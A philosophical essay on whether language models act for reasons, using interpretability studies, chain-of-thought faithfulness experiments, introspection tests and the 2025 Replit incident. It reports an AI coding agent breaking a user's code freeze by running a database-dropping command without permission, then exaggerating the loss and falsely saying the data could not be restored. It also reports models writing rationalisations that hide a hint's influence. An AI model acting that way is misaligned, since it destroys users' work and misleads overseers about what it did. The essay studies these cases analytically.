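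This fits a practical syllogism quite well. The line should end in a word that rhymes with "grab it", "rabbit" rhymes with it, and a comparison will lead up to "rabbit". The experiment is also good evidence for the causal part of the theory, because Lindsey and colleagues changed the model's internal state and saw the output change too. By contrast, the probe that read the Othello board from a model's internal activity could have found information that the model never used.

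The evidence that the model was trying to rhyme is less clear. The original second line of the moonlight poem ended in "night", which rhymes with "light" in the first line. With "green" injected, it ended in "verdant green", which doesn't. A poet who had planned to end on "green" would normally drop it on noticing that it didn't rhyme, but the model wrote a grammatical line leading to it. So the part of the model that builds a line towards its last word seems to work whether or not that word serves the larger aim of rhyming. The model may still have had that aim, since the rhyme features did select the word in the ordinary case, and the researchers had forced "green" on it. But because the aim was overridden without any sign of resistance, it is a weak candidate for something the model wants.

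Davidson's pro attitudes include urges and social conventions, so someone could argue that a trained disposition to rhyme when a user asks for a couplet is enough for a model to act for a reason. Many critics would reply that acting for a reason requires understanding, which a language model lacks. Wong reports this objection in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) and notes that simpler kinds of action may not need reasons at all. He also points out that philosophers usually assume a creature can act and ask which of its movements are actions, whereas for an AI system the first question is whether it can act at all. Wong compares trying to answer this by studying a system's inner organisation, as a physiologist would, with observing its behaviour, as a field biologist would. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model's inner organisation, but to learn how it produced particular lines rather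 than whether it can act. Their findings would support the claim that it wrote "like" *in order to* reach "rabbit" only if we already had grounds for thinking that it does anything for a purpose.

We also don't know how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, on which a model plans only if a representation of a later word helps cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this definition in a simple case, where a representation of "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a".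 With rhyming couplets, models often identified the rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

### Getting what you planned by accident

Even if a model had a desire and a belief that caused what it did, it might not have done it intentionally. Davidson's example is a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his hands to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally, and it seems that he did not act at all.

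In Roderick Chisholm's example, a man sets out to kill his uncle and unknowingly runs him over on the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the climber's case basic deviance, because the movement was not an action. It calls the nephew's case consequential deviance, because he was driving intentionally but killed his uncle by coincidence.

In the version that Ward and colleagues use, the nephew is so nervous that he loses control of the car, so his case also has the climber's problem. Their test of intention gives the right answer about the nephew because it works from his beliefs, in which his uncle and the pedestrian are two people. This would not help with the climber, who has no false beliefs about what loosening his hold would do. If an observer treated the loosening as his decision, the test would count getting rid of the weight as intended, because holding on would have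 suited him just as well if the weight were sure to go anyway. The test identifies what somebody wants, and the climber did want to be rid of the weight. The problem lies in how that desire brought about the result.

David Armstrong proposed that the causal route has to match, at least roughly, the steps of the agent's reasoning. This handles an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, in which a gunman misses his victim by a mile but frightens a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman's reasoning was that the bullet would kill the victim, so it doesn't match what happened. Davidson was unsure whether this repair worked in general, and he thought the climber's problem was insurmountable. Adding another step doesn't help, because if the climber's belief and desire made him want to loosen his hold, that further desire might unnerve him too. Davidson concluded that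 nobody could spell out *how* attitudes must cause an action, though he still believed that they must cause it. Most defenders of the causal theory have been more optimistic and have proposed repairs.

An invented example shows how two of these repairs would work for an AI system. A company asks a scaffolded agent to clear a jam in its email server. The agent saves a plan in its notes to check that nobody is sending a message and then restart the server. The disk is nearly full, and the notes fill it. The server crashes and restarts automatically, which clears the jam. Saving the plan caused the planned restart, but the agent had not yet issued any command to restart the server.

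One repair requires the agent to guide what happens, meaning that it keeps track of how things are going and would correct them if they went wrong. A driver whose car is rolling straight down a hill is guiding it, even with her hands still, if she would turn the wheel when it drifted. The climber has no such control over his trembling hands. A scaffolded agent can guide its tool calls to some extent, because the software returns the result of each call and the model can change its next step in response. The crash happened outside this loop, so on this repair the agent did not restart the server.

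Another repair requires that what happens be sensitive to the content of the intention. The climber's case fails this condition, because the fright would have opened his hands in the same way if he had wanted to let the rope out slowly. The crash fails it too, because any other text of the same length as the plan would also have filled the disk.

In another version of the example, the disk has plenty of room, but a forgotten maintenance script searches new files for the word "restart" followed by the name of a server, and restarts that server. The content of the notes now makes a difference, because the script would have restarted the print server if they had named it. A loose version of the sensitivity requirement would count the restart as something the agent did. A stricter version, which covers the whole plan, would not, because the agent planned to check first, and the script would have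 restarted the server even if the check had found somebody sending a message. The guidance requirement also excludes the restart, since the agent had no opportunity to hold back.

If the plan had contained only the words "restart the email server", the script would have done exactly that. That makes it harder to explain why this isn't an ordinary tool call, because the software that carries out tool calls also searches the model's text for a set form of words and runs the corresponding command. Sensitivity can't separate the two cases, and guidance can't easily do so, because in both the agent can't call back the restart command once it has gone out. The difference seems to be that the agent was not relying on the script. If it had known about the script and written the note to set it off, we would have much the same grounds for calling the restart the agent's doing as with any tool call.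 This is close to Armstrong's idea that the route must be one the agent reasoned about. The repair therefore works only for a system with something like beliefs about how its outputs take effect, and whether language models have such beliefs is part of the dispute.

The rhyme experiment can be read as a test of sensitivity, because the researchers changed the planned word and the line usually changed to match. It is a weaker test of guidance. An experimenter could test guidance by forcing an unexpected word into the middle of the line and checking whether the model still completed the line sensibly and ended it with "rabbit".

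### A wrong account of a right answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the final digits and works like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

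When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. In that conversation, they found the same features behind the answer as before, so the model had not switched methods. They suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever adjustments made its sums come out right.

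Somebody might reply, following Davidson, that both accounts could be true, since we can describe the same event in more than one way. A person who adds in columns does it with neurons, and the neurons don't carry the 1. But the schoolbook explanation implies that the 9 in 95 depended on adding 3, 5 and a carried 1, while in the model it depended on a rough estimate of the whole sum. The explanation is closer to the truth about the ones digit, because the model did combine 6 and 9. So it is partly right, perhaps only because any good way of adding has to deal with the last digits somehow.

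This is a mistake about method. If the model had a reason for writing "95", it was presumably that the user wanted the sum, however the model did the arithmetic. A person can also answer for a good reason and be wrong about how their brain found the answer. The addition case therefore shows that a model's explanations of itself can be wrong, but it isn't evidence for or against the model having reasons. We need a case in which the explanation concerns why the model chose one answer over another.

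### A hint in the question

Researchers get such cases by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that someone thinks the answer is B. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably made the difference, although some answers change by chance. The researchers then check whether the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer, mentions the hint. Suppose a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model mentions it in 10 of those 40. The disclosure rate is then 25 per cent. The other 60 answers don't count, because there was no influence to disclose.

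Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when they biased models towards wrong answers, the models often wrote out reasoning that justified those answers. *What's the plan? (2026)* cites Chen and colleagues (2025) as evidence that newer reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do this too. These cases closely match Davidson's distinction. An argument for B, even a bad one, is a reason to answer B and can make the answer look sensible. But if the model would not have answered B without the hint, the argument alone does not explain why it did.

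*Lie to Me (2026)*, a paper about how faithfully reasoning models report their reasoning, describes studies with differing results. One team found that three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that team tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, and only on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

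The high figure shows that DeepSeek-R1 could mention hints, so a general inability to report what is in the question does not explain its silence about the helpful ones. *Lie to Me* takes the difference to suggest that disclosure depends on whether the influence seems good or bad. A more innocent explanation is that a hint pointing to a wrong answer will often conflict with the model's own working, which gives the model something to discuss, while a hint pointing to the right answer may just agree with the working and may not have influenced the answer at all. To decide between these explanations, we would need to look only at puzzles that the model gets wrong without a hint. All three of these reasoning models came out by early 2025, and the rates for current models could be quite different.

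A reader who commented on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's account of its research, connected this behaviour with the rhymes. In both the poem and the faked calculation, the model settles on the ending first, then finds the words or steps that lead to it. If this is right, the same ability is harmless in the poem but misleading in the calculation, because people expect a calculation to show how the result was reached, but don't expect a line of verse to show how the poet chose its last word.

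*What's the plan?* also concludes that a model that rationalises a suggested answer must be planning, because it must have that answer in mind before it writes the reasoning. This doesn't seem to follow, because the hint remains in the text that the model reads each time it produces a token. The hint could therefore push every step a little towards B without the model ever having settled on B. To investigate, a researcher could use Lindsey and colleagues' method to look for a representation of the hinted answer at the start of the reasoning, suppress it, and see whether the argument reached a different conclusion.

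### Deliberation, report or rationalisation

A chain of thought might be deliberation, in which case writing it is part of how the model reaches its answer. It might be a report of a process that goes on elsewhere in the model. Or it might be a rationalisation in the everyday sense, a respectable case for an answer that has some other source. (Davidson used "rationalization" for any explanation that gives the agent's reason, with no suggestion of dishonesty.)

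Whether a chain of thought is deliberation is fairly easy to test, because an experimenter can change the chain. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and then checked the answer. If a mistake that should change the answer does change it, the written steps were producing the answer, and if it doesn't, they probably weren't. The paper also cites evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with how the chain of reasoning is built. So there may be no general answer to whether chains of thought are deliberation, just as there is none for the things people say while making up their minds.

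The three possibilities can also overlap. Suppose a hint makes the model produce a one-sided argument for B, and the argument then makes it answer B. The argument is a real step towards the answer, since deleting it might change the answer. It is also a rationalisation, because the hint determined which side it took, and an incomplete report, because it leaves out the hint. Similarly, a person who wants to buy an expensive car might list its advantages and then be persuaded by the list. An experiment that edits the chain and one that plants a hint can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model without either being wrong.

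People also give reasons that can't have been their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential 1977 review by Nisbett and Wilson of experiments in which this seemed to happen. The review has serious methodological problems, and others have cited it for more than it claimed. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people work out their reasons by interpreting themselves, as they would interpret somebody else, and accepted that people often get the cause right this way. They did not conclude that reasons don't cause actions. Their view is quite close to what Lindsey and colleagues say about addition, where the model gave the kind of explanation people usually give.

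Davidson expected mistakes of this kind. A man poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. He may sincerely believe that he did it out of mercy and be wrong. Davidson saw no threat to the causal theory in this. The theory explains the man's mistake, because he has both motives and is wrong only about which one made him act. If reasons only had to make sense of actions, it would be hard to say what his mistake was. The same applies to a model that gives an argument for B and leaves out the hint. When we call its reasoning unfaithful, we assume that something in particular caused the answer.

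The comparison with people is less close in the hint experiments than in the addition case. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects explained what they had already done, as the model did when the researchers asked about its sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer, unlike a later explanation. Readers who only want to know whether B is correct can check the argument on its merits, regardless of whether the argument or the hint produced the answer. But to predict what the model will do next time, when the hint points to C, they need to know what caused the answer, and they can't learn that from a good argument for B.

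## What did the coding agent do when it deleted a database?

To ask why something acted, we have to say which action we mean. In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to change anything. We could say that it produced some text, ran a command, deleted more than two thousand records or harmed a business. Philosophers disagree about whether descriptions like these refer to one action or several.

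### The code freeze

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out Replit, a service that builds applications from instructions in ordinary language. Replit's agent is a scaffolded agent, and The Stack reported that it ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models in Lemkin's project. By the ninth day, Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". Hackaday (2025) reported that his standing instructions to the agent included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters.

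On 18 July, Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent reported that the database appeared empty. The database had held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent then told him that it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

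Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the live application's production database and that this should never have been possible. He promised a refund and a postmortem, according to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*. Until then, Replit had used a single database for previews, testing and live data.

The agent's messages exaggerated the loss. They described the data as unrecoverable and the destroyed work as months' worth, although Lemkin had been building the application for nine days. According to Heise, he said that the data were real but the application was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole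 sequence of events. Masad's post confirmed the deletion but did not name a command. The evidence about the command therefore comes mainly from the agent.

A "push" command changes a database to match the structure defined in the application's code. Drizzle, which makes one such tool, says that it compares the tables and columns in the code with those in the database, then changes the database to remove the differences. If a table has disappeared from the code, the command can delete the table and its records. Lemkin's project may have used this tool or a similar one. The agent told him that the command had dropped his tables and replaced them with empty ones, which is consistent with how such a tool works.

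The order of events fits less well, because the agent said it saw the empty results before it ran the command. If the tables were already empty, something else had emptied them, perhaps an earlier command from the same agent. If the queries came back empty for some other reason, the command may have deleted data that was still there.

### One action or several

If the command did the damage, as the agent claimed, we can compare the agent with Anscombe's man at the pump. She held that moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the house's water supply and poisoning the people inside are four descriptions of one action. Each wider description is true because of some further circumstance. Moving his arm is working the pump because his hand is on the handle, and refilling the water supply is poisoning the people because somebody has contaminated the water. His arm may also cast a moving shadow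 on a rock. Casting that shadow is another description of the same action, but the action probably isn't intentional under that description.

Davidson took the same view of the person who alerts a burglar by turning on a light. After flipping the switch, the person has nothing more to do, because the current lights the bulb and the light alerts the burglar.

Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), held that an action is someone's having a certain property at a certain time. Flipping a switch and alerting a burglar are different properties, so he counted them as different actions. He could also point out that the person alerted the burglar by turning on the light, but did not turn on the light by alerting the burglar. If turning on the light and alerting the burglar were the same action, it is hard to see how the "by" relation could hold in only one direction. A defender of the one-action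 view can reply that we use "by" to show how one description explains another, and explanations depend on how we describe things.

The one-action view also implies, oddly, that the agent had finished harming the business within seconds of issuing its command, before anybody had noticed or lost any work. Judith Jarvis Thomson raised this problem with a shooting whose victim dies later. On the one-action view, the killer has finished killing the victim while the victim is still alive. The usual reply is that an event can gain new descriptions long after it is over, just as a birth can become the birth of a president. Goldman avoids this form of the problem because he treats harming the business and issuing the command as different actions, but he still has to say when the harming takes place.

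Goldman said that one action can *generate* another in several ways. In causal generation, the second action consists in bringing about an effect of the first. In conventional generation, a rule makes one thing count as another, as when a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window. In simple generation, the circumstances are enough, as when someone who jumps six feet outjumps George because George has only jumped five. The table applies both theories to the database deletion.

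| What the agent did | The circumstance that makes the description true | How the row above generates it, for Goldman |
|---|---|---|
| Emitted tokens | The model produced some text | It is the starting point |
| Issued a tool call | The text had the format that the software treats as an instruction | Conventionally |
| Ran the command | The software carried out the instruction | Causally |
| Deleted the data | The command dropped tables that held records | Causally |
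| Harmed the business | Lemkin needed the data and spent time recovering from the loss | Causally |

Anscombe and Davidson would read the first column as five descriptions of one action, and Goldman would read it as five actions. The list omits some of what the agent did. Running the command also broke the freeze, because Lemkin had made a rule against changes, which is another case of conventional generation. The agent broke the freeze and deleted the data by running the command, but it did neither by doing the other. Goldman drew such cases as a tree, in which one action generates two others on separate branches. Deleting *live* data is an example of simple generation, because it needed no extra effect, only the circumstance that testing and the live application shared a database.

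Neither theory gives a way to count the actions at the bottom of the list. The model produced the command as several tokens, and nothing happened to the database until the call was complete. Similarly, the man at the pump moves his arm up and down many times, and we can call this one long action or a few hundred short ones.

### Where the agent's part stops

In "Agency" (1971), Davidson wrote that people never do more than move their bodies, and that nature does the rest. He still held that people turn on lights, because moving a finger is turning on the light, given the wiring. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description of an action to include more of its results or squeeze it to leave them out. Similarly, a language model may never do more than produce tokens while other software does the rest. But even if a model "only outputs text", it could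 still have deleted the data, just as someone who only moves a finger can turn on the light.

If "the agent" means the whole system, including the software that carries out tool calls, then the agent's actions include carrying out the call. The software is then more like the nerves between a person's brain and hand. If it had garbled a harmless call and run a destructive command instead, the system would have made an error even though the model had not.

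Who did something can also depend on whether another person was involved. If Lemkin had typed the command himself, we would say that he deleted the database. If he had asked an employee to bring the database into line with the code, and the employee had run the command, we would say that the employee deleted the data and Lemkin gave the order. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that we usually stop tracing a harm back through its causes when we reach somebody's free and informed act. An employee can understand an order, see that following it would be a disaster, and refuse.

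An agent's tool call is much more like a typed command than a spoken order. The software that receives it checks its form and runs it, so there is nobody on the receiving end to whom the deletion could be attributed. Some tools do refuse commands, though. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a version of the database tool Prisma that, when it detects an AI agent, refuses to run its most destructive commands until a human consents. The refusal is more like a locked door than an employee's objection, but the consent involves a second person in the deletion.

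The same question arises about Lemkin's messages to the agent. The Stack began its report by saying that a chief executive had managed to delete his own production database, as though he had typed the command. On the one-action view this could be literally true. If the agent never does anything intentionally, it does nothing by accident either, and the closest action that led to the deletion is Lemkin's. He would have unintentionally deleted his database by intentionally sending a message. His order to change nothing doesn't rule this out, because people often accidentally cause what they were trying to prevent.

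Lemkin's own description was mixed. He called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and in the next sentence complained that it "ignores all orders". A hammer can't ignore an order. (Who should pay for the damage is a further question, since people can be liable for what their tools do.)

According to Replit's documentation, its agent can no longer modify the production database. But when someone publishes the application, any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database carry over. So if the agent removed a column in development, a person could remove it from the production database by publishing. By Hart and Honoré's standard, it would matter whether that person knew publishing would remove the column.

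### Counting errors and locating the mistake

When asked to explain itself, the agent listed five points: it saw empty queries, panicked, ignored the directive, ran a destructive command without asking, and destroyed months of work. On the one-action view, the last three describe a single event, though "months" is an exaggeration. On Goldman's view they are three actions, and he could count many more, because deleting one record is a different property from deleting another and there were at least 2,402 records (1,206 + 1,196).

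This affects how to calculate an error rate. Suppose the agent made 200 tool calls and one of them wiped the database. Counting by tool call, the error rate is 0.5 per cent. Counting each deleted record as an error would mostly measure the size of the database. The tool call is a sensible unit because it is where the system could have done something else, and Goldman can use it too by counting trees instead of actions. But this rate gives a wiped database the same weight as an unauthorised change to a button's colour, so harm needs a separate measure. The agent's false claim that Lemkin couldn't restore the data was a second error on either theory, because the agent made it later, in answer to another question.

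A log of the agent's text would contain the command `npm run db:push`, which doesn't mention deletion. If the command worked like Drizzle's, the tool determined which tables to drop. A log of the database would show the dropped tables but not the instruction to change nothing. To find out what happened, an investigator needs entries at each level and a way to match them. Replit's checkpoints come fairly close, since they save the code, the conversation and the connected databases together. However, the agent creates them at milestones, so they might not show which of several commands between two milestones emptied a table.

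The levels also help us classify the mistake. If the agent's explanation is roughly right, it ran the command intentionally, to repair the database, and deleted the data unintentionally. Its mistake would then be a false belief, or something like one, about what the command would do. The case is harder if it foresaw the loss and went ahead. Madden calls losses of this kind failures of the tools rather than of the agents. He was promoting a new version of Prisma, which labels each planned change to a database as, for example, "additive" or "destructive" before running it. He has a good point about the deletion, because the command's name gives so little warning. But Lemkin had forbidden *any* change, so running the command would have broken the freeze even if it had repaired the database.

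An experimenter could test these two failures separately by replaying the session on a copy. In one version, the tool would warn that the command was about to delete 2,402 records. If the agent then stopped, one could reasonably say that it had originally deleted the data by mistake. In another, the tool would report that the command was safe, and Lemkin's directive would appear immediately before the agent's next step. If the agent still ran the command, it would be hard to explain the breach of the freeze by saying that the directive had lost its influence during a long conversation. Neither test relies on the agent's own account of its reasons or settles whether a model can know what it is doing.

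Replit's remedies also apply at different levels. With the databases separated, the same command would delete only test data. Easier restoration reduces the harm after a deletion. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. Correcting this should make false claims about restoring data less likely. Masad said the company was working on a planning-only mode, in which the model could write the same command but no software would run it.

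That last measure, a mode without tool calls, is the most relevant to the freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze, and reported that the agent had broken it again seconds later. In a mode without tool calls, the agent could not break a freeze, however the model interpreted his instructions. SaaStr still doubted that the mode would truly enforce one, perhaps because users have to leave it to build anything.

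## Does a model know what it is doing? The test of the inserted word

An investigator who replays the deletion on a copy of the database doesn't need to trust the coding agent's account of itself. With a person, we would usually start by asking what they were doing. Someone sawing a plank can say so with her eyes shut, and can usually say why. Anscombe thought this ability was part of what makes the sawing intentional. If she was right, it matters whether a language model can distinguish what it meant to do from what it didn't.

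### Anscombe's shopping list

Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to an action only if certain kinds of answer make sense. If a man knocks a cup off a table and says that a face at the window made him jump, he has given a cause and refused the question, as he would if he said he wasn't aware he was doing it. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, quotes her list of answers that count as accepting the question. They mention something in the past (such as an injury to avenge), interpret the action, or mention something in the future. Someone who says "For no particular reason" also accepts the question, but Anscombe held that if nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

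"I wasn't aware of that" works as a refusal because people normally know what they are doing without having to look. Anscombe compared this knowledge to the way people know the position of their limbs. They can usually say whether a knee is bent without working it out from a tingle in the knee. She called this knowledge, and not merely an ability to say something, because people can get it wrong.

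Some philosophers think that people know what they are doing through feedback from their own bodies. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, replies that this feedback arrives too late and covers too little. It takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, but a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she will write before she picks up the chalk. People also know their actions better under broad descriptions than under narrow ones. For example, someone raising her arm knows that she is raising it, but not which muscles are contracting.

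Anscombe explained the difference between this practical knowledge and ordinary knowledge with two lists. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. Suppose both lists have butter on them, but the basket contains margarine. The shopper has made a mistake in what he did, and he corrects it by going back for butter. The detective has a false belief, and he corrects it by changing the word on his list. Anscombe compared an agent's thought about what she is doing to the shopper's list. Philosophers now say the two lists have opposite directions of fit.

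Davidson objected that people can do something intentionally without knowing they are doing it. Someone who presses hard with a pen to make ten carbon copies may doubt that the tenth is legible. If it is, he made ten copies intentionally. One response is that practical knowledge covers only what a person intends, and that the person has to find out the rest by looking. Ozaltun, in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, rejects this as a reading of Anscombe, who was talking about knowledge of what actually happens. A language model might have the first kind of knowledge without the second, since it might register what it was about to say and still be wrong about whether it said it.

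### A word that Claude did not choose

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced experiments on whether Claude models can report their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes one in which he wrote a word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant it:

1. The model reads a sentence, for example about a painting that hangs crookedly, and a request for the word that comes to mind.
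2. Instead of letting the model answer, the researcher fills in its reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The next message asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Typically the model replies, correctly, that it was an accident.
4. The researcher runs the same conversation again, but adds a pattern that stands for "bread" to the model's internal activity while it processes the sentence, before the inserted word.

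To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. When Lindsey added this pattern, the model became more likely to reply that it had meant to say the word. It also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. One explanation was so strange that the model then withdrew it.

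Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. He compared the rate of disowning when the matching pattern was added with the lower of two baseline rates, one with no pattern added and one with the pattern for an unrelated word. Suppose a model disowns 45 of the 50 words when nothing is added, 40 when the pattern is unrelated and 20 when it matches. The effect is then (40 − 20) / 50, or 40 percentage points. Lindsey gives the actual rates only in graphs, but he writes that the drop was significant within a certain range of the model's layers, that it was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and that many older models showed it to some degree. His best-known figure, a success rate of about 20 per cent, comes from a different test with no inserted word, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a concept he had injected.

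The unrelated patterns matter because any disturbance might have made a model more willing to accept the word. Lindsey also tried adding the matching pattern later, while the model processed the question about whether it had meant the word. This had no similar effect, so the pattern for "bread" has to be active before the word appears, not just when the model answers.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest drop across all the layers and strengths he tried, which tends to overstate the effect because the measurements are noisy. He used only one wording of the question, and he acknowledges that his injected patterns may represent more than the word he intended. Models aren't exposed to such patterns in training or ordinary use.

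*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it isn't independent, because Lindsey co-wrote it. G. and Lindsey used Llama-3.1-70B, a model released by Meta. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and in some trials they began its answer with "Haggis is". The model then had to say whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. In five subject areas where it reliably noticed, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. G. and Lindsey then replaced what the model had stored while reading the question with what it stores for "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 in four of the areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the reverse test, the model chose its own food and they swapped in the stored activity for haggis. The model could then wrongly report that somebody had tampered with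 its answer. This happened in all eight areas they tried, at least for some timings of the swap.

G. and Lindsey call the activity they swapped the model's stored intent. But that activity came from a question about haggis, so a simpler explanation is that the model may be comparing its answer with what it takes the user to have asked for. An answer about pizza would then look wrong because the user seemed to have asked about haggis, whatever the model had intended. The original experiment partly avoids this problem because every conversation in it contains the same request. But the patterns Lindsey injected also came from requests to talk about a word.

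### Remembering an intention or working it out

The case for calling this practical knowledge rests on where the answer comes from. A model could in principle decide whether it meant "bread" by the detective's method, rereading the sentence and judging whether "bread" is a likely response to it, as any outsider could. But in Lindsey's experiment the answer changed while the words in the conversation stayed the same, so the answer depends on something an outsider reading the text can't see. In ordinary use, the model's activity before a word also produces the word, much as the planned "rabbit" shaped the line leading up to it. The same state therefore produces the word and later supports the claim to have meant it. Anscombe used a phrase from Aquinas for this, calling practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands".

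The model's reaction to a mismatch also resembles the shopper's. When the inserted word conflicts with the earlier activity, the model apologises for the word, as though the mistake were in the performance. But trained assistants apologise easily. A better test would be to ask the model which word it had meant instead, and compare its reply with the word it was about to produce when the researcher intervened. If the two usually matched, and injecting a pattern changed both together, it would be much harder to attribute the apology to trained politeness.

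Someone who thinks the model is only inferring can argue that it seems to make the comparison only when asked. G. and Lindsey could make their swap after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict, and still reverse the verdict. A shopper who knew what he was buying only when he compared his list with his basket would be in much the same position as the detective.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because "Did you mean to say that?" is a question about the past. Teichman leaves such questions out of his account of Anscombe because they bring in memory. People also rely on memory to say what they meant a minute ago, and nobody concludes that they didn't know at the time. We need to find out whether the model registered anything while the words were being written. G. and Lindsey have some evidence that it did. Llama's predictions were less confident when it continued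 somebody else's opening than when it continued its own, even when nobody asked about it. However, this reaction and the explicit verdict used different mechanisms. The verdict changed when the researchers transferred all the stored activity except the part that tracks surprise, but not when they transferred only that part.

A second worry is that the model may not be reporting an intention. Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the model's representation of the sentence. Perhaps this made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" became a natural reply. The model could then reread the altered sentence and infer that it must have meant the word. Lindsey allows for possibilities between rereading the text and consulting a stored intention, and his experiment shows only that the answer draws on something more than the text.

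Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard. They hold that a system introspects only if it represents its own states as states, so a report that merely depends on those states isn't enough. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal quantity passed a threshold would be reliable, but it wouldn't be monitoring anything in their sense. Their experiments concern Lindsey's other test, in which a model has to notice an injected concept. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept, with no interference inside the model. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even after being told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not that anyone has interfered with them.

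Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that large open models could tell that something was odd but couldn't reliably say what had been injected. The more favourable *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that models detect injections at moderate rates with no false alarms, and that the ability comes from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. None of these papers runs the inserted-word test, where content does matter, because a pattern that matches the word lowers the apology rate more than an unrelated one. A general alarm for odd states can't explain that difference, but a check of whether the pattern matches the word could.

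Even a perfect result would leave Anscombe's question open. She denied that calling an action intentional refers to some extra feature accompanying it, so finding an internal state that the model's answer depends on would not be finding its intention. On her view it would matter more whether the model's answers to a series of "Why?" questions fit together with what it does. By that standard, the invented story about "bread" does badly, and so does the schoolbook account of addition that an earlier Claude model gave. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further. He accepts Lindsey's findings but says that a report counts as a commitment only if the speaker can be challenged over it and bears the consequences. He adds that no evidence about behaviour could show that a system meets this condition. Experiments therefore can't refute his view, but Lindsey's results can't support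 it either.

### The cat that cannot say so

All of this concerns what a model can say about itself, but Anscombe did not think a creature has to be able to say anything to have intentions. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It (2020)* quotes her remark that "brutes" can have intentions although they have no distinct way of expressing them. She thought a cat's movements as it stalks a bird no more express its intention than a car's stalling expresses that it is about to stop. She disagreed here with Wittgenstein, who had written of the natural expression of an intention. A groan naturally expresses pain, but on her view only words, or gestures with an agreed meaning, express an intention.

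It is hard to see how Anscombe could hold both that people know their intentional actions without observation and that cats act intentionally. *Conceptualizing Agency*, by Zhang and Varshney, reports the philosopher John Schwenkler's summary of her view, which begins with the condition that a person acts intentionally only if they know they are doing it. Under this condition, a cat would stalk intentionally only if it knew that it was stalking. Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, answers that she had two kinds of intention in mind. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on animals (2017)*, he holds that the cat's intention exists only in its stalking, whereas a person can have an intention, and state it, before acting on it. *An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency* instead modifies her theory so that animals fall between plants, which only grow and maintain themselves,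 and people, who are conscious of what they are doing.

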